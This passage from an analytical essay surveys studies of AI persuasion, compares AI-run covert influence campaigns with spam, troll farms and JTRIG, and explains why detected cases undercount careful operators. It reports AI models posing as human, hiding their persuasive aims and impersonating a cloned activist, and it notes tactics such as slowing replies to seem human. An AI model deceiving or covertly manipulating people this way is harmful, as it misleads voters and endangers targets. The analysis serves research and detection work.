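*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half.

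When the researchers made AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Participants also found the restricted AI more human-like. A persona in a private chat may therefore have to give up most of AI's advantage to avoid looking automated. This matters less on a forum, where a long comment that arrives two hours later is normal. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more.

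Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effects had mostly faded. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A short-lived effect could still help an operation timed for the day before a vote.

Newer models also do better against political advertising. A 2025 study of 10,417 people by Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. A 2026 study of 19,145 people by Chen and colleagues, using newer models, found chatbots more persuasive than videos. On immigration, a conversation raised support by 20 percentage points and a short video by 13.5. The chatbots had more time to persuade, since they typically wrote over 600 words and the video lasted at most a minute.

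Hiding the AI seems to add little persuasive power. In the 2025 study, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that admitted it was an AI, although this was tested with only one model and one issue. Operators still have a reason to hide it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain considered political outreach less acceptable if it came from an AI or if it openly aimed to persuade them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the models also hid their aim, which was to get participants to sign a petition.

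All these participants differ from the readers of covert comments. They chose to take part in a study for pay, and in the two Hackenburg studies they typically spent 9 to 14 minutes in a conversation. In the 2026 study, the researchers also excluded anyone who failed an engagement check. Someone scrolling past a comment about a bridge hasn't volunteered for a study, may stop reading after a few words, and can see the angry reply underneath. The effects on such readers are probably much smaller.

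Covert operators can also do things that the experiments didn't test. They can surround a reader with a dozen apparently independent supporters, return to the same person every week for a year, or exploit an existing relationship, as those who cloned the activist did. The last tactic could matter a lot, since Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts.

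### Spam and troll farms as rival precedents

JTRIG may be the wrong model for most known AI campaigns, because many were commercial. LKM was a working advertising agency, the Malaysian platform was a product for sale, and the Kenyan operator used one template for politicians and retail brands. None of them needed foreign policy goals, intercepted phone calls or legal advisers.

Commercial spam is a better model for these cases than JTRIG. A spammer sends huge numbers of cheap messages, expects nearly everyone to ignore them and makes money from the few who respond. Some operators don't need any responses because they are selling the appearance of popularity, and a customer who wants a million views may be satisfied even if none came from voters. An investigator who looked for invoices, reused templates and accounts bought in bulk would probably understand LKM's network sooner than one who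 followed the JTRIG model and looked for a government and its strategy.

Troll farms are a closer match than JTRIG for AI-run campaigns that try to sway a public debate. Russia's Internet Research Agency had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout in 2016, but Schroeder and colleagues note that it also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so those two measures may not capture everything it achieved. JTRIG also did some work to sway public debate, judging by the short-lived Twitter accounts that Al-Bassam found.

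But spam is a poor guide to deception aimed at a particular person or institution. A spammer can move on to the next address when someone doesn't reply, but the operators who cloned the activist wanted to reach people who knew him, and those approaching people in Syria needed someone with access to Uyghur units. JTRIG's papers describe the problems of this work unusually well, such as sounding like the right person, remembering what the alias said last month and explaining why the alias can never meet in person.

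More of the known AI-run campaigns resemble spam and troll farms than resemble JTRIG's operations. The cases that resemble JTRIG may still matter more to the people involved, since an Iranian who confided in the cloned activist could have gone to prison if the conversation had reached the authorities.

### Operations that nobody caught

The number of known cases is unreliable because most came to light only when somebody caught them. Suppose investigators catch half of 100 careless operators but only 5% of 100 careful ones. They would know of 50 careless operators and five careful ones, so about 91% of known operators would be careless, although the true share is half.

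Published cases are weak evidence that AI campaigns are clumsy and rarely find an audience. Anthropic describes the cases it published as its most notable and novel rather than typical, and it often acted before an operation could build an audience. For public campaigns, published cases can instead overstate the typical reach, because a campaign that reaches millions of people is more likely to attract a journalist than one that reaches 40.

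Private deception is probably the most undercounted form of covert influence. A fake friend leaves no group of matching accounts for researchers to find, and a target who believes the story doesn't know there is anything to report. Spam is visible almost by definition, so spam-like campaigns may seem dominant partly because investigators can see them.

JTRIG's papers are valuable here because they came from a leak rather than an investigation of a failed operation. They describe some work that JTRIG's targets had not exposed, including the infiltration of hacktivist groups. The leak has its own biases, since Snowden could take only what he had access to and journalists chose what to publish, but these differ from the biases of a list of operators who got caught.

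In the Zurich experiment, the operators revealed how many accounts they had started with, which is rare. Reddit failed to stop 13 of the 34, or 38%, but that figure comes from one fairly small operation on one platform, so applying it elsewhere would be unwise. Platforms could get better estimates by running their own test accounts and counting how many their detection teams miss.
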